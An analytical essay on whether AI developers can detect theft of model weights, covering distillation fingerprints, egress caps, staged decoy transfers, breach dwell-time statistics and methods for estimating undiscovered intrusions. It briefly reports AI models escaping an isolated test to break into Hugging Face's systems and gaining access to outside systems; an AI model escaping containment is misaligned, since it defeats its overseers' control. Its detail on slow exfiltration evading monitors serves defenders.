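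The agencies' complaint is about firms that queried models and kept the answers, which is different from stealing the weights. But if a state stole a model and trained a public one on its answers, most observers would attribute the similarity to ordinary distillation, and the theft could go unnoticed.

A developer can sometimes tell the difference by comparing its weights with the rival's, if the rival publishes them. Moonshot did so with K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Thakur and Khoury's test distinguished copied models from distilled ones, at least for small models. A positive result would be strong evidence of theft, but a negative one would not rule out that the rival stole a model and distilled its own from it.

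The developer can also consult its own records, since anyone who distils a model through the developer's service must send it questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company recognized such campaigns by their repetitive prompts. It also describes a network of middlemen that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the September warning, including accounts that work around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately. If a rival's model closely resembles the original and the records contain far too few questions to explain the resemblance, theft becomes more plausible. But the middlemen mix their traffic with that of genuine customers, so the count of questions is rough.

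A developer can also mark its model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes marks that remain detectable in a model trained on them, and tests the method with 100 models trained on marked answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. It acknowledges that the proportions in real life may be less even, in which case most alarms could be false. If a developer checked 2,000 models, two of which had been trained on its marked answers, and the test wrongly flagged 1% of the others, there would be about 20 false alarms and at most two correct ones. The developer adds the marks as the model writes, so a thief who runs the weights with his own software produces answers without them. A rival's model that strongly resembles the original but carries no marks would therefore deserve a closer look.

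The clearest case of theft would be a rival model that resembles one the developer has never released, because nobody outside could have distilled the unreleased model through the developer's service. Banerjee thinks unreleased models are also among the most valuable to steal, because a state could use one to speed up its own AI research.

### A thief who shows the copy to nobody

If the state's researchers ran the stolen model only on computers without an internet connection, outsiders would see at most the results, such as better software or faster progress, which could equally come from the state's own talent. The developer would have no file to inspect and no service to query, so every fingerprint in the literature would be useless to it. It would learn of the theft only if somebody with access to information from inside the state told it.

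An intelligence agency might be able to do that by intercepting messages, breaking into the state's own network or recruiting someone who works there. Agencies do tell companies about foreign copying. In April 2026 the White House promised to share intelligence about distillation with AI companies, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). Kratsios's accusation also included the claim that Moonshot had built a platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models. If this is true, American agencies can sometimes see what happens inside a Chinese company.

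The White House memo is weaker evidence than it looks that agencies discover what developers miss. OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly accused several of the same firms by the time of the memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Victims of distillation also have records of the questions put to their models, while a developer whose weights a spy copied last year may have no record of the theft. It is also easier for an agency to investigate a company that sells its model to the public than a military laboratory.

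An agency that does learn of a theft may decide not to warn the developer, or may warn it only vaguely. If the developer suddenly closed the exact route the thief had used, the thief's government might realize that someone was watching it and find the source. An agency is more likely to warn the developer if it learned of the theft in a way it can safely reveal, such as a search of a rented server. Developers could help by giving agencies software that recognizes their models' weights, so that an investigator who found an unlabelled terabyte of data could identify it.

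Defectors have revealed thefts of technology before. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents on the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. But nobody can count on a defection, and a defector may know what his government has without knowing how it broke in. Prosecutors usually need a suspect they can arrest, such as the former Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets. They can expose an employee who helped a state if somebody first suspects him, but they are less likely to expose a hacker who never left his own country unless an agency has already identified him and is willing to say so publicly.

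Suppose, with invented figures, that agencies have a 5% chance each year of exposing a theft by a closed state and telling the developer, and that defectors and prosecutors together have a 2% chance. The developer would have a 30% chance of finding out within five years and a 51% chance within ten. The theft need not stay secret forever, as the optimist says, but on these figures the developer would probably release several more models before learning of it, and the thief could take those by the same route.

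Nobody knows how often thefts that developers miss come to light later, and a single dramatic case would not establish the rate. A documented warning from an agency about a theft the developer had missed would at least prove that developers can find out this way. For that, the developer would have to say what it knew beforehand, when the theft took place and when the warning came. A record of several such warnings would also show whether they usually contain enough detail to act on.

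Researchers could test fingerprints without waiting for a theft. They could give a developer an unlabeled mix of disguised copies, distilled models and unrelated models, then publish how many it identified correctly and how many it wrongly flagged. The test would show how well fingerprints work against a state only if the people disguising the copies knew the fingerprinting method and had a large training budget. Even a method with a perfect score would reveal a theft only if the developer could test a stolen copy.

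The routes that depend on insiders need a different kind of evidence. Historians could take a spy agency's own list of successful thefts, from an archive or a defector's papers, and check what share of the victims knew about the theft within five years. The list would cover thefts of blueprints and documents, and it would come from a state that had failed to protect its own secrets. But it would include thefts that the victims never noticed, which a count based on victims' reports cannot.

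## The reply that copying can be caught as it happens

A warning that arrives years after a theft comes too late to save the stolen model and perhaps its successors. The other reply to the pessimist is that a developer can notice the copying while it is happening. Its investigators would then have fresh logs and perhaps an intruder who is still logged in, and they might stop him before he has the whole file. This would be unlikely to work for most secrets, because a password or an email takes a fraction of a second to send, but model weights can take much longer.

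### Why weights are easier to watch than other secrets

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that model weights are unusually easy to guard because they are so large. Defenders more often protect things like dissidents' emails or source code, which are small enough to go unnoticed in an office's ordinary traffic. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* adds that weights can leave a data center only physically, such as on a hard drive carried out the front door, or through the internet connection. If physical security is perfect, the developer needs to watch only the connection.

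Greenblatt proposes an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. At the extreme, he suggests, a developer might cap total uploads from its inference servers, the machines that run the model for customers, so tightly that an attacker who had completely taken over those servers still couldn't get the weights out. This is a bold claim, because most defences fail once an intruder controls the machine they run on. The cap would have to run on separate equipment that the attacker does not control.

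RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that answers requests and resists copying. The model's architecture is harder to protect because many more employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. RAND also assumed that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

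The cap also has to leave room for the model's answers. Text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a cluster of servers that writes 10 billion tokens a day sends out about 40 gigabytes, or 2% of the size of a two-terabyte model. A cap on each cluster can therefore be strict. A hundred such clusters send out four terabytes a day, so a cap on the whole company would have to let through enough data for two full copies of the model every day. Images and video need far more room than text.

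A strict cap on uploads is more practical when models reason at length before they answer. A reader commenting on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3, both now old, probably used more computing power than the original GPT-4 for each token the customer saw. A cluster of a given size would therefore send out less text.

### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 27 minutes. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of that speed, copying it would take 18.5 days.

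| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 2 TB | Copied after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 2.25 GB (0.1%) |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 0.225 GB (0.01%) |

Half an hour is a realistic time for a fast response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wrote this rule for AI models that misbehave, but applying the same deadline to a theft shows how much a cap on transfer speed helps. At 10 Gbit/s, the thief would finish copying the file three minutes before the deadline, even if the alert came the moment he started. At 10 Mbit/s, he would have copied only a thousandth of the file by the deadline.

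A cap also gives the developer more time to detect the copying. Suppose staff have a 2% chance each day of noticing an intruder who is copying weights. If each day's chance is independent, they would have a 31% chance of catching the intruder within 18.5 days and a 98% chance within 185 days. In practice, monitoring that misses the copying one day will often miss it the next for the same reason, so the 98% figure is too optimistic.

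The intruder in the invented case took 100 gigabytes a night, an average of 9.3 Mbit/s. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would have kept him copying until about day 120 instead of day 20. In that time, his employers might have run out of patience, or he might have made a mistake.

However, a slow theft can take longer than a developer keeps its logs. At 1 Mbit/s, copying the two terabytes takes more than twice the standard 90-day retention period. A developer that noticed the copying on the hundredth day could stop it with about half the file taken, but would no longer have the records of how the thief got in. A developer that slows thieves down therefore has to keep its logs for longer.

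### An intruder with a year to spare

An intruder who can stay for 393 days, about as long as the intrusions that Kutscher described, needs an average of only 0.47 Mbit/s to copy all two terabytes, so a cap of 1 Mbit/s would not stop him. With a cap of 0.1 Mbit/s, the copying would take five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete, but the cluster could send only about 270 million tokens a day.

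A developer that can't operate under such a strict cap can total the outgoing data over a longer period. Suppose a cluster sends out one terabyte of genuine traffic a day, and the developer's daily estimate of that traffic is typically off by 10 gigabytes in either direction. The thief adds about 5 gigabytes a day, too little to stand out on any one day. After 100 days the thief has about 510 gigabytes, but the accumulated error is typically only 100, because random errors partly cancel and so grow with the square root of the number of days. An alarm set at three times the typical accumulated error would go off at around day 35, when the thief had about 9% of the model.

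This works only if the errors are random. A forgotten backup job that sends 5 gigabytes abroad every night would look just like the thief, however long the developer counted. Someone must first trace every regular flow of data to its source, which is tedious but useful in itself. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that introducing egress limits forced the company to understand how data was leaving its systems, and that this helped it detect and respond to threats.

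*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes checking the content of the traffic as well as its volume. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. A stream of raw numbers should score much higher than ordinary answers.

### What developers say they do

In 2024 RAND sorted defences into five security levels by the attackers they could probably stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. It placed interfaces that resist copying at level 3. RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed significantly, so the levels reflect informed judgement, not test results.

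Developers have since set their own standards, some of which borrow from RAND's. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Outsiders cannot tell from these recommendations whether the company has followed them.

Anthropic activated its own standard, called AI Safety Level 3, in May 2025. The company described its egress limits as preliminary and experimental, and expected to lower them until stealing the weights before somebody noticed would be very difficult. It gave no figure for the cap, so an outsider can't tell which row of the table applies. It also introduced two-party control, under which an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

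The standard covers criminal gangs, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The pessimist worries most about sophisticated insiders, insiders who work for a state, and state hackers who specifically target the company, all of whom the standard leaves out. An egress limit slows state hackers as much as any others, but Anthropic did not claim that its defences as a whole would stop them.

In August 2026, after several incidents in which its models gained access to outside computer systems, Anthropic described further changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It said that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that hold weights. The security drive had begun in April, and Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A developer also needs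 an egress limit to restrict how much data can leave, because blocking by default only restricts where it can go.

Monitoring inside Anthropic still had gaps that summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's own risk assessment, notes that offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic said two weeks later that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced models as agents. A company's admission of such gaps is more credible than praise of its own defences, because the company gains little by inventing a weakness.

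Some of the strongest measures are still plans. In the October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for signs of theft or sabotage. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It keeps parts of the roadmap secret to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to judge the list. It also concedes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

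Isolated networks would go further than any cap, because the machines that hold the weights would have no direct connection to the internet. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted whether such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. The prototypes mostly tested how much isolation would slow down the company's work, and Anthropic did not focus on the physical security that isolation would also require.

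The company has also built a prototype of inference verification, which checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic wants this mainly to detect tampering, but the comment on Greenblatt's post mentions research that applies the same idea to theft. If a checker can confirm that outgoing data is what the model would have answered, anything else in the traffic should stand out. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault. That is a promising sign of sensitivity, though an intruder, unlike a fault, would try to avoid detection.

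OpenAI announced its measures in August 2026, after its models escaped an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It said it was further restricting access to weights and had added controls to isolate risky workloads, so that breaking into one would not by itself give access to the internet. It is also investing in using its own models to test this isolation continuously with simulated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also promised stronger monitoring throughout development. These measures are meant largely to contain AI models, but a barrier between a server and the internet also obstructs a thief. OpenAI did not mention a cap on outgoing data in its announcement.

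Outsiders have checked only a small part of this. Anthropic holds several security certifications that require audits, and outside auditors suggested important improvements to the first design of its level 3 controls. The certifications offer some reassurance that the company runs an orderly security programme, but they do not show whether anyone would notice two terabytes of data leaving. Anthropic also plans an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, but it is about the summer's incidents. A more general check is possible under an April 2026 amendment to the company's safety policy, which lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request external review of its risk reports (Anthropic, 2023).

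### Copies that leave with permission

Developers regularly move weights between data centers, often at full speed because customers are waiting for the new model. An alarm triggered by every two-terabyte transfer would go off for all of these, and staff would soon ignore it. The developer therefore needs a list of approved transfers to compare with its network records. If it approved 50 copies last year and the records show 51, someone has to explain the extra one.

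Insiders are harder to catch in this way because some of them have permission to handle the weights. Two-party control helps because one dishonest employee then needs a colleague's approval, and the request is recorded. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its 2025 standard, which suggests how difficult the rest of the problem is.

A cloud company that runs a model for customers holds a copy of its weights, and the developer's egress limits do not apply to the cloud company's network. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent protections, including audit logs, penetration tests and safeguards against insiders. Even with such requirements, a developer depends on the supplier to notice a theft and report it. Suppliers' staff have already misused more limited access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors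 at data-labelling firms used Anthropic's models without permission for several weeks, though nobody took weights.

People disagree about whether Anthropic's protections extend far enough. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company falls short of the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Part of the disagreement concerns people at partner companies who can physically access the machines but aren't authorized to read the weights. Nobody can settle the question from public documents, because neither Anthropic nor its partners have published how often their monitoring catches test attempts.

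A developer's overall chance of detecting a theft depends on all the routes a thief might take. Suppose that 60% of thefts would go through its own network, where it catches 95%, and 40% through suppliers, where it catches 30%. It would catch 69% overall. Raising the detection rate on its own network to 99% would add only about 2 percentage points to the total, while raising the rate at suppliers to 60% would add 12. The developer may still prefer to work on its own network, because it can do so without negotiating with anyone.

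### Testing the alarm with harmless transfers

A developer can also stage thefts of a decoy file to get an upper bound on the share of transfers its monitoring misses. It can fill the decoy with random numbers and send it to a server it owns. It might count a theft as caught if somebody stops the transfer before a tenth of the file has left.

Even if the staff catch all 30 such transfers, they might still miss some in future, because the perfect record could be luck. If the true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰. This is 21% for a miss rate of 5%, so luck could easily explain the record, but only 4% for a miss rate of 10%. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which the chance falls to 5%, which is about 9.5%.

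Dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximation of the bound. The staff would have to catch about 300 transfers in a row to bring it down to 1%. A single miss among the 30 tests would raise the bound to about 15%.

Thirty repeats of one transfer on the same afternoon would be closer to a single test, because whatever caught the first would probably catch the others. The bound also holds only for the kinds of transfer the team tried. If all 30 were fast, but half of real thefts were slow and the alarm never detected slow thefts, the developer would catch at most half of all thefts even though it caught all 30 test transfers. It could divide the 30 tests equally among fast transfers, slow transfers and transfers by employees with permission, but catching all ten of one kind would leave a bound of about 26% for that kind.

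Slow transfers are especially hard to test. A full copy at 1 Mbit/s takes 185 days, so 30 undetected copies in a row would take 15 years. The team could run many tests at the same time, but one lucky discovery might then expose them all, so the tests would no longer be independent. The team can save time by ending each test as soon as somebody catches it, but this saves less time when monitoring is worse.

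Anthropic already hires penetration testers to try to break in, and OpenAI is automating its simulated attacks. Neither has published how many test transfers of files as large as a model's weights its staff caught. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its models escaped in July 2026, so it is also worth asking which attacks a company tried.

A company can publish test results while keeping its methods secret. Anthropic's October roadmap gives results for a different kind of test, in which an automated system looked for ways past the company's safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. A developer could publish how many staged transfers it tried and how many it caught, by broad type, without explaining how its team carried them out.

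## What dwell-time figures can say about intrusions nobody found

Much of the disagreement is about how many intrusions stay hidden. The pessimist's worry applies to only a small share of thefts if victims eventually discover nine in ten, but if they discover one in ten, most developers that lose their weights will never learn anything from it.

Nobody has measured that share for AI developers. The nearest thing to evidence is the dwell times that security firms publish from the breaches they investigate. Mandiant's median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 days in 2025. An optimist could reasonably doubt that a theft would stay hidden for years when the typical victim now discovers an intruder in two weeks.

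### Mandiant's figures since 2011

Mandiant bases its 2026 report on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks in 2025. The report gives its results as percentages, which fit a total of about 410 cases, 54 of them ransomware. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false names to earn money for their government. The victims' own staff noticed 52% of the intrusions first, outsiders such as the police or security firms noticed 34%, and the attackers announced the other 14%.

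Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, but the rise may be due to chance. With about 410 cases whose dwell times vary this widely, chance alone could put the median anywhere from about 9 to 19 days.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also reports that dwell time rose from 11 to 25 days when victims learned of the breach from somebody else. That category apparently includes both victims who received a ransom note and victims who were called by the police. For breaches reported to the victim by an outsider other than the attacker, Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, gave a median of 26 days for 2024, and the figure for 2025 is also 26.

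| Year | Median dwell time | Victim's staff noticed first | Lasted over a year | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 6% | – | – |
| 2014 | 205 days | 31% | – | – |
| 2017 | 101 days | 62% | – | – |
| 2019 | 56 days | 47% | 21% | 14% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 59% | 14% | 25% |
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% | 11% | 18% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% | 6% | 23% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% | 6% | 13% |

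The first row is not quite comparable with the last. Mandiant's *M-Trends* for 2011 drew mainly on economic espionage and on crimes such as the theft of card numbers, in which the intruder wants to stay hidden. One of its captions also describes the measure as the time from the earliest evidence of the intrusion to Mandiant's involvement. That would include the time the victim took to hire consultants, though that delay could hardly explain a difference of 400 days.

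The mix of victims in each firm's cases probably matters more. IAPP's *Breach study little self detection third parties pose risks* (2012) says that, for the same year, the security firm Trustwave reported an average dwell time of 173.5 days when outsiders reported the intrusion and 43 days when the victim detected it. But 44% of Trustwave's cases came from the food and drink industry, while many of Mandiant's came from aerospace, communications and computer companies.

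Even within Mandiant's figures, the sample makes a large difference. The global median for 2015 was 146 days, but ASIS International gives Mandiant's regional medians as 520 days for Asia-Pacific and 469 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2019 the Asia-Pacific median was 54 days. Companies there are unlikely to have become nearly ten times faster at detecting intrusions in four years, so Mandiant's clients in the region had probably changed.

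Security firms sometimes disagree even about whether dwell times are rising or falling. Mandiant's median fell from 24 to 21 days in 2021, while Sophos' *Attacker dwell time increased by 36 percent* (2022) reported a rise for the same year. The median also depends on whose customers are counted. For 2024, Mandiant's median was 11 days, while Sophos (2025) reported a median of 2 days across all its cases but 7 days for its incident-response cases, where a victim calls for help after an attack. The other cases came from customers whose networks Sophos monitors continuously, so it discovers intruders there sooner.

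### How ransomware shortens the median

Deploying ransomware reveals the intrusion and so ends its dwell time. Steven Stone of Mandiant said in Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* that victims may discover ransomware quickly for this reason, and not because their defences have improved. In half of the ransomware cases that Sophos investigated in 2021, the attackers had also copied data, on average about four days before they deployed the ransomware. A spy who copies data has no reason to deploy ransomware afterwards.

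The steepest proportional drop in Mandiant's series came in 2020, when the median fell from 56 to 24 days. Ransomware rose from 14% to 25% of Mandiant's cases that year, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*. To estimate roughly how far this alone could have moved the median, we can assume that victims discovered every ransomware case within a week, which somewhat exaggerates the effect, and that other cases took as long to discover as before.

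In 2019, 14 of every 100 cases were ransomware. If those were the shortest cases, the 50th shortest overall was the 36th shortest of the other 86, or 42% of the way up that list. In 2020, with 25 ransomware cases per 100, it was the 25th shortest of the other 75, or 33% of the way up. By Mandiant's breakdown for 2019, moving from 42% to 33% shortens the median from 56 days to about 35. The growth of ransomware could therefore explain up to about two-thirds of the drop.

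The regional figures support this. The global median dwell time more than halved in a year when the median rose in two of the three regions. In the Americas, where more than 27% of cases involved ransomware, it fell from 60 to 17 days, SecurityWeek reported. It rose from 54 to 76 days in Asia-Pacific, where ransomware cases declined, and from 54 to 66 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Ransomware's share of cases rose again in 2023, from 18% to 23%, and the median dwell time in ransomware cases fell from nine days to five. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) remarked that detection had "improved" because attackers had helped a bit more. Google Cloud, which owns Mandiant, acknowledged that ransomware helps lower the overall median but still called the new figure of 10 days "a big win for defenders".

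It also acknowledged that Mandiant's own test attackers need only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. SecurityWeek had objected a year or two earlier that dwell time has no consistent relation to harm. Dwell time is an especially poor measure of harm when the target is model weights, because a thief with a fast connection can copy them in half an hour.

### Evidence of better detection

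Ransomware cannot explain the fall in median dwell time since 2020, because its share of Mandiant's cases has halved over that period. Excluding ransomware, the median was 45 days in 2020 and 36 in 2021. For 2025, Kutscher's team reports that victims discovered 40.5% of non-ransomware intrusions within a week and 59% within a month, which puts the median at roughly 15 days. Leaving out ransomware makes almost no difference to the 2025 median.

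Very long intrusions have also become rarer among those that victims discover. Among intrusions that lasted more than a month, the share that lasted over a year was 28% in 2018, 35% in 2019 and 16% in 2025. Leaving out shorter intrusions keeps the growing number of quick cases from distorting the comparison.

The decline in dwell times could be the result of better detection, or it could have occurred because spies who were once found after three years have become skilled enough to avoid being found at all. It is impossible to tell which from the dwell times of discovered intrusions.

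The figures that exclude ransomware also cover much more than espionage. They include fraud and extortion over stolen data, in which the criminals may also reveal themselves. In 2025, attackers announced 10% of the non-ransomware cases. The 122-day median for espionage is a better guide for a developer worried about spies, though it too covers only discovered intrusions.

Victims got better at noticing intrusions in the early years. In Mandiant's cases, the share of intrusions that the victim's own staff noticed first rose from 6% in 2011 to 62% in 2017. Computer Weekly's *What's to be done about data breach discovery?* describes a similar change in Verizon's annual breach report, where the share of breaches discovered by outsiders fell from 92% one year to around 70% the next. But Mandiant's share has not returned to its 2017 level. Ransom notes lower it, but even without ransomware cases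 it was 53% in 2025.

### Intrusions missing from the average

Suppose that intruders break into 100 companies in a year. In 60 cases the intruders use ransomware, and the victims discover the intrusion after 5 days. In the other 40 the intruders are spies. The victims discover 20 of these intrusions after 300 days and never discover the other 20. The 80 known intrusions have a mean dwell time of 79 days and a median of 5 days.

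The following year the companies improve and discover 35 of 40 spies, again after 300 days. The mean rises to 114 days and the median stays at 5. A manager who judged the companies by their mean dwell time would conclude that they had become worse, although they missed only 5 intrusions instead of 20. If they had discovered no spies, their mean would have been 5 days, the lowest of the three.

The median dwell time rose by three days in 2025, and the share of intrusions that victims noticed themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Investigators were also finding old intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that stayed in place for 393 days on average. The longer median may therefore reflect more capable spies, more successful searches for them, or chance.

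Including undiscovered intrusions could raise the median dwell time a great deal. The following examples count each undiscovered intrusion as longer than any discovered one. If Mandiant's clients missed 23 intrusions for every 100 they discovered, the median for all 123 would be about a month. If they missed 77, it would be about six months. If they missed more than they discovered, there would be no median, because most intrusions would never end in discovery. The published median of 14 days is compatible with any of these cases.

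Long intrusions eventually enter the figures, but too late to correct those for earlier years. *The Blue Team Myth* (2015), a forensic investigator's blog post, says that *M-Trends* for 2014 included an intrusion that had lasted 2,982 days, more than eight years. The intruder was active throughout 2011, 2012 and 2013, but the intrusion could not appear in the figures for those years.

Some omissions make defenders look slower than they are. As the same post points out, figures like Mandiant's describe organizations that called in consultants. A company whose staff remove an intruder within an hour has little reason to call them, so such cases are missing from the figures.

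Even discovered intrusions may have lasted longer than recorded. If the logs go back only 90 days, investigators may record a dwell time of 90 days for an intruder who has been inside for 300.

### Break-ins too recent to have come to light

Suppose spies break into 100 companies on the same day, each company has the same chance of discovering its intrusion on any day until it does, and discovery takes three years on average. After *t* years, the companies will have discovered a share 1 − *e*^(−*t*/3) of the intrusions, which is about 49% after two years.

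After *t* years, the mean dwell time of the intrusions discovered so far, in years, is 3 − *t* *e*^(−*t*/3) / (1 − *e*^(−*t*/3)). After two years it is about 325 days, less than a third of the true mean of 1,095 days, because the intrusions that take longer to discover have not been found yet.

| Years since the break-ins | Share discovered | Mean dwell time of those discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 172 days |
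| 2 | 49% | 325 days |
| 5 | 81% | 670 days |
| 10 | 96% | 960 days |

Anyone who surveyed these companies after two years would think that victims usually discover a spy within a year, and the survey would be accurate about every case it included.

Mandiant groups its cases by the year of the investigation, not the year of the break-in, so old intrusions enter its figures when somebody discovers them. If the number of break-ins were the same every year, this would remove the bias, at least for intrusions that are eventually discovered. But if break-ins grew by 30% a year and took three years to discover on average, the mean dwell time among each year's discoveries would be only about 613 days, because recent break-ins would be overrepresented.

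AI developers are especially exposed to this effect because their most valuable files are new. If a developer first had a model worth stealing three years ago, it can't yet have discovered a theft of that model that takes four years to detect. At the discovery rate in the example, even a theft on the model's first day would have a 37% chance of being undiscovered.

### Estimating the hidden cases

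Extending the curve of discoveries into the future requires assuming that somebody eventually discovers every intrusion. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 spies are impossible to detect, and that the companies discover the other 60 after 1.2 years on average. After two years they would have discovered 49, the same number as in the first example. After one year they would have discovered 34, compared with 28 in the first example, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two cases would become clearly different only later. After five years the totals would be 81 in the first example and 59 in the second.

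A more direct approach is to search old records using what has been learned since. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș looked for past zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it becomes public. They took malicious files known to exploit flaws that were by then public, and searched an antivirus company's records from 11 million computers for appearances of those files before the flaws became public.

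"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were used that early. The attacks had lasted about ten months on average before anyone discovered them. Researchers can therefore count some of the attacks that victims missed, but only where the attackers' method has since become known and the records survive. They cannot search for attacks that used a flaw that is still secret, so the count is a minimum.

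Searches of whole networks can reveal intruders whose tools nobody has seen before. Mandiant's report on 2011 describes a record number of intrusions discovered during corporate acquisitions. Many buyers had begun to check for signs of compromise as part of the purchase. One had a policy of searching each acquired company's network before connecting it to its own, and found an intruder that way.

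A policy like this is useful for estimating hidden cases because the buyer searches whether or not it suspects a break-in. If a buyer searched 40 companies and found intruders in 6, it would estimate a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 30%. Calculating such a rate requires the number of companies where the search found nothing, which Mandiant did not give. Companies that others want to buy may also attract more spies than most, so their rate could be higher than that of other companies.

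Searches also miss some intrusions. Mandiant identified 63 compromised machines at one technology company, and only 12 contained malicious software. A search for malicious software alone would have missed the other 51, which Mandiant found through leftover scripts, registry entries and similar traces. If a search detects only half of the intrusions present, the buyer has to double its estimate from 15% to 30%. The buyer could measure the detection rate by planting traces of invented intruders before the search, much as a developer can stage transfers of decoy files.

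To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch. Companies could also estimate their total number of intrusions this way, using two independent detectors. Suppose their own staff find 30 intrusions, a government agency finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The staff have found 12 of the agency's 20, or 60%. If they found 60% of all intrusions, the total is 50. The two lists contain 38 different intrusions, so 12 remain undetected.

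The calculation assumes that an intrusion on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails if some intruders are hard for everyone to notice. In the earlier example of 60 criminals and 40 spies, the companies caught 30 criminals and 2 spies. If a second detector does equally well, about 15 intruders, practically all criminals, appear on both lists. The method then gives an estimate of 68 intrusions when there were 100, and of 19 still hidden when there are 51.

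Estimating the number of spies separately would avoid this bias, but the two detectors would catch the same spy only about once in ten years, and the method gives no estimate without such an overlap.

The opposite error arises when one discovery prevents another. If the staff remove an intruder in March, the agency cannot discover him in June, so the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. For a reliable estimate, the detectors would have to examine the same stored records without seeing each other's results. Mandiant's published split between intrusions found by victims and those found by outsiders cannot be used instead, because it counts each intrusion only under whoever noticed it first and so contains no overlap.

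### Data that would settle the question

Security firms could improve the existing figures by grouping intrusions by the year they began and updating the counts as victims discover more. A table for 2020 would show how many intrusions from that year victims had discovered after one year, two years, and so on. Firms would need to list espionage separately and state which start dates were uncertain because logs had expired. Such tables would show whether victims are discovering spies faster, but not how many they never discover.

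To estimate how many intrusions go undetected, somebody has to search networks chosen without regard to whether anyone suspects an intrusion, and publish all the results, including searches that found nothing. The searchers should plant test traces to measure what they miss, and two teams should search at least some of the networks separately. Intruders that are hard for both teams to find would still distort a comparison of the teams' lists, but the planted traces would give some idea of how much.

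There are so few leading AI developers that a team could search all of them instead of a sample. If the team detected 80% of planted intruders, and real ones were no harder to detect, it would have an 80% chance of discovering the intrusion if one developer were compromised, and a 99% chance of discovering at least one if three were. But it could easily miss a thief who copied the weights and left before the oldest surviving log begins. Developers would therefore need to keep longer records for several years before such a search could establish much about past thefts.

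## Intrusions found after years, and what their victims could still learn

Discovering an old intrusion helps the victim only if there is still something to learn from it. The table lists seven intrusions that victims discovered late, most of them after several years.

| Victim | Access began | Discovered | Who noticed | What the intruders took | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel, a telecoms company | 2000 or earlier | 2004 | An employee | Technical papers, business plans, emails | Executives' stolen passwords |
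| Yahoo | August 2013 | November 2016 | Law enforcement | Data on 3 billion accounts | Never established |
| Starwood hotels (later part of Marriott) | July 2014 | September 2018 | A contractor, after a database alarm | Up to 339 million guest records | Partly established |
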